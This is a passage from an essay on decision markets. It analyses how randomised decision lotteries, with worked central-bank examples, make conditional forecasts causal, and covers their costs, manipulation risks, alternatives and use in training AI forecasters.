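Dividing by the probability also corrects the price of Dynomight's rigged coin. Traders overpaid for the coin because they expected a refund if it turned out to be bad. Suppose the organiser flips the higher-priced coin 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. If the coin turns out to be rigged for tails, the organiser still flips it one time in 20, and the buyer then loses 20 times her stake. Her expected loss is the same as if the organiser always flipped it, so the contract is worth 59 cents, which matches the coin's 59% chance of heads.

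The bank's officials could even go on favouring cuts in bad economies. Suppose they really drew lots at every meeting, with a 90% chance of a cut in a bad economy and a 10% chance in a good one, and kept a record of the odds. Of the 340 cuts, each of the 270 in a bad economy counts 1/0.9 times, and each of the 70 in a good economy counts 10 times:

weighted rises = 162 / 0.9 + 7 / 0.1 = 180 + 70 = 250

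weighted cuts = 270 / 0.9 + 70 / 0.1 = 300 + 700 = 1,000

That gives 25%, the interventional answer, from the same record that gave 50%. Traders don't need to know the state of the economy or the odds when they bet, as long as they trust that the odds are genuine and never zero. *Securities Based Decision Markets* makes the same point about forecasters in general.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the lottery is necessary. If an action has no chance of happening, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from any report, so no payment rule can give both of them a reason to be honest. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that when forecasts alone determine the decision, an organisation can still get an honest estimate of how good the recommended action is, but not of how good the alternatives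 are.

### What the lottery costs

If the organisation picks an action that had a 5% chance, it pays forecasters 20 times the usual score, or 100 times if the chance was 1%. The average payment stays the same, but the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use the budget to set a minimum chance for each action. If the largest unscaled payment is $1,000 and the budget is $20,000, each action needs a chance of at least 5%, and the organisation can give the remaining probability to the action it prefers. With two actions and a budget under $2,000, no lottery works, because each action would need a chance above 50%.

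There is also the cost of making worse decisions. Suppose the central bank's policy is to cut at every meeting, which is the best policy in the invented country, except that a coin decides 5% of the time. Half of those tosses go the wrong way, and each wrong decision raises the risk of higher unemployment by 13 points:

0.05 × 0.5 × 13 ≈ 0.3 points per decision

With the lottery, unemployment would rise after 25.3% of meetings instead of 25%. Under the bank's existing rule of mostly cutting in bad times, it rises after 32%. If the bank changed that rule because of forecasts tested by the lottery, the chance of a rise would fall by about 7 percentage points per decision, less the 0.3 points the lottery adds. While the bank keeps its existing rule, the lottery doesn't make rises more likely, since a coin toss at every meeting would also lead to a rise about 32% of the time.

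The lottery's main purpose is to make honest forecasting worthwhile, which requires only a chance that each forecast will count. The forecasts are available before the first toss. Using the same lottery as an ordinary experiment would be impractical, because the bank would need about 100 cuts and 100 decisions not to cut before the 13-point difference was twice its standard error. A bank that meets eight times a year and tosses a coin at 5% of its meetings would take 500 years to collect that many.

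### Thin trading

In the example, a "no cut" contract counts only 2.5% of the time. Suppose it sells for 30 cents when it should sell for 38. A buyer expects to make 0.025 × 8 = 0.2 cents, much less than her 30 cents would earn in a savings account.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* avoids this by changing the contract. The buyer pays 30 cents and gets no refund. If the coin lands on no cut and unemployment then rises, the contract pays $1 divided by the probability of the action, here $1 / 0.025 = $40. On average it pays 0.025 × 0.38 × $40 = 38 cents, so she expects to make 8 cents. She also can't lose more than she paid, so the organiser doesn't have to collect more money from her later.

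The risk moves to whoever sells the contracts. Supporters of cancelling 99.9% of markets suggest insuring against this risk. A $10,000 subsidy to attract traders would become $10 million that the organiser pays once in 1,000 times, and an insurer with many such clients could take on the risk for slightly more than $10,000. Alternatively, an exchange could open 1,000 markets and announce that only one, drawn at random, will count, which seems workable for a large exchange. For one company with one question, rare payments would still put off traders who dislike risk, although the theory assumes that traders don't mind it.

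### Leaders who overrule the draw

Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who hires the slower developer because of a lottery is "simply not credible". If traders doubt that the officials will accept the result, the bias returns. Suppose the officials accept every draw in a good economy but overrule a draw of "no cut" in a bad one. If the market refunds trades whenever they overrule the draw, the "no cut" contract counts only in good economies. It then costs 20 cents while the "cut" contract costs 25 cents, so cutting looks harmful.

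A partial solution is to make the bets depend on the result of the draw, whether or not the officials follow it. A "no cut" draw is then followed by a rise in 60% of bad economies, where the officials cut anyway, and in 20% of good ones. The overall figure is 32%, compared with 25% after a "cut" draw. This comparison understates the benefit of cutting but has the right sign. An outside body could also carry out the draw in public, which would make it embarrassing for the officials to ignore the result. Leaders will probably accept a lottery most easily when they are nearly indifferent between the options, which is also when choosing at random does the least harm.

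The method can work for one-off decisions, since traders respond to the chance of being paid. But the harm from a single wrong decision doesn't average out. Dynomight hopes that NATO doesn't randomise a no-fly zone. If declaring one raised the risk of nuclear war by 10 percentage points, randomising with Hanson's two dice and a coin would add about 0.14 percentage points to that risk, which is far too much for a better forecast.

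An organisation can randomise its own actions, but not others' decisions or the results. A company that fears a lawsuit from Apple can't randomise whether Apple sues. A central bank can randomise whether it cuts its interest rate, but not whether inflation reaches 2%.

### Does a lottery let the rich buy policy?

The critic who gave the bronze bull example thinks randomisation can't fix futarchy. If the lottery merely overrides some of the market's decisions, the bias barely shrinks, as in the example with the 48-cent price. The critic argues that if bets count only when the lottery decides, rich traders can buy the policy they want.

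The critic's example is a government contract that could go to Pork, Inc. or to a better firm, Honest Little Guy. Officials follow the higher price 80% of the time, and a coin decides 1% of the time. If Pork keeps its price high, it wins the contract without the coin 79.2% of the time. Its bets count only when the coin chooses it, which happens 0.5% of the time. It could therefore stake about 158 times the value of the contract and still expect a profit. A trader who knew that Pork was the worse firm would tie up as much money to oppose it and almost never get paid.

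The arithmetic is right if the stakes stay the same while the chance of settling falls to 0.5%. But if the payouts grow 200-fold to match, pushing the price up costs Pork as much on average as it would in a market that always settled. Pork could then afford to lose at most about 79% of the contract's value. That is still a lot to spend on misleading officials, and Pork may succeed if few people trade against it. The same danger exists in any market that officials consult, even without a lottery.

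The critic also claims that once officials act on a price, traders must take that into account, and the price becomes observational again. This seems wrong for bets that count only when a fair coin decides, because what officials do with the price on other occasions can't affect whether those bets pay.

Randomising can change what the bets measure. If employers expect the bank to follow the price, a coin toss that goes the other way will surprise them, so the market estimates the effect of a surprise decision. If the public knows that a coin decided, nobody will read a cut as a sign that the bank is worried. An ordinary cut might worry some firms into hiring fewer people, so a bank that wants its forecast to include that effect should keep the toss secret until employers have responded.

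The lottery also gives every listed proposal some chance of adoption, so a lobby with an unpopular idea would fight to get it listed, or list it in two slightly different forms to double its chances. Hanson's random rejections avoid this because they only block changes that the system had approved. However, which option counts as "the change" is partly a matter of convention, since a government that rejects a stimulus package in a recession is also choosing to let the recession run.

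### Avoiding the lottery

In *Mantic Monday* (January 2026), Scott Alexander proposes a method that needs no random decisions, because people bet today on what the conditional prices will be the day before the decision. He accepts that it misses anything traders still don't know by that day. In his example, each voter knows that business is good for her, but nobody has put these impressions together before the election, and the cheerful voters re-elect the government.

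This weakness matters most for organisations with inside knowledge. If traders never learn what the bank's officials know, bets on the later prices will be as misleading as the prices themselves. Suppose instead that traders find out the state of the economy in time on 80% of occasions. The expected prices are then

with a cut: 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 50 = 30 cents

without a cut: 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 23 = 35 cents

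The advice is right, but the benefit looks like 5 points instead of 13. Below about 68%, the advice would be wrong. A lottery works even if traders never learn the state of the economy.

The proposal also depends on good prices the day before. If one candidate is then 99% sure to win, hardly anyone will research the market on the other, so a manipulator can move its price for little money. A voter who can wait until that day can read the first pair of prices. The second pair helps people who must choose earlier, such as the finance minister who decides in January about a cut in June. For her it is an easy improvement, provided the officials have few secrets.

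*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* avoids the lottery by scoring forecasts against something other than the outcome. In its example, a company choosing between two product lines has its own rough evidence about which would sell. It asks experts to forecast what that evidence shows, pays them for accuracy, and uses their answers to choose. Since the company can check its evidence whichever product it picks, the experts gain nothing by steering the choice.

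In simulations with evidence that was right two-thirds of the time, learning programs did about as well as a calculation that used everyone's information. But the company needs evidence about each option that is independent of the experts' evidence and reflects how the option would turn out. A firm with customer tests of both products may have this, but a central bank with a record in which rate cuts coincide with bad economies doesn't.

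### Training AI predictors on randomised decisions

Thin trading matters less if the forecaster is a language model, because it doesn't have to tie up savings or be drawn in by a large payout. Alexander expects such systems to answer questions for pennies. They still need training that rewards the right answer, and scoring a model only on cuts that the bank chose to make trains it to forecast 50%.

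The simplest remedy is to train the model on decisions made by lottery, and to say so in each question. The model's answer had no influence on those decisions, so the model can't improve its score by steering them. After training, people would ask about a real choice in the same form, such as "If a lottery chose a cut, how likely would unemployment be to rise?" The grocery experiment is somewhat encouraging, since training on survey answers about random prices helped far more than any change of wording.

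If organisations randomise with uneven odds, developers can divide each penalty by the recorded probability of the action. On the bank's weighted record, a model that always answers 25% has an average penalty of 0.19, while one that always answers 50% has 0.25, so training now favours the interventional answer. However, a few examples dominate the weighted average. The 70 cuts in good economies carry 70% of the weight, and if unemployment happened to rise after 12 of them instead of 7, the weighted risk would rise from 25% to 30%. Developers would need decisions from many organisations to average out this chance variation.

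Those organisations would also have to be willing to randomise their decisions. List (2026), in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term*, argues that signing up for an experiment is effectively a choice of treatment and creates the same kind of bias. Suppose central banks agree to lotteries only when the economy is good. A model trained on those lotteries would learn that a cut lowers the risk from 20% to 10%, and would underestimate the benefit in a bad economy, where a cut lowers the risk by 20 points. Developers could reduce this problem by giving the model data on the conditions in which each lottery took place. They can't fix it if no bank randomises in a recession, because the model would then have to extrapolate how the effect changes.

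### Natural experiments

Sometimes chance settles a decision without anyone planning it. Dynomight describes Hanson's idea of a market on what follows an election, where bets count only if the vote is extremely close. Voters who fear a war may favour one party, which biases an ordinary conditional market. But when a handful of votes decides the result, the winner is almost random, so people can use the market to compare the parties fairly.

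But a close result can have effects of its own. In Dynomight's example, one candidate likes to cast doubt on elections. If the opponent wins narrowly, there are riots, and foreign rivals exploit them to start wars. The market would then make the opponent look dangerous, although she would be the safer choice after a clear win.

A central bank's closest equivalent to a randomised decision is an evenly split committee whose decision depends on which member is off sick. Forecasters could bet on what follows an interest rate cut decided this way, and developers could collect such votes to train a model. Committees probably split most often when the state of the economy is unclear, so forecasters and developers would learn little from these votes about cuts in a severe recession. Somebody also has to check that the absence was due to chance, because a member who stays at home to avoid blame for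 an unpopular decision is responding to the economy, as the voting members are.
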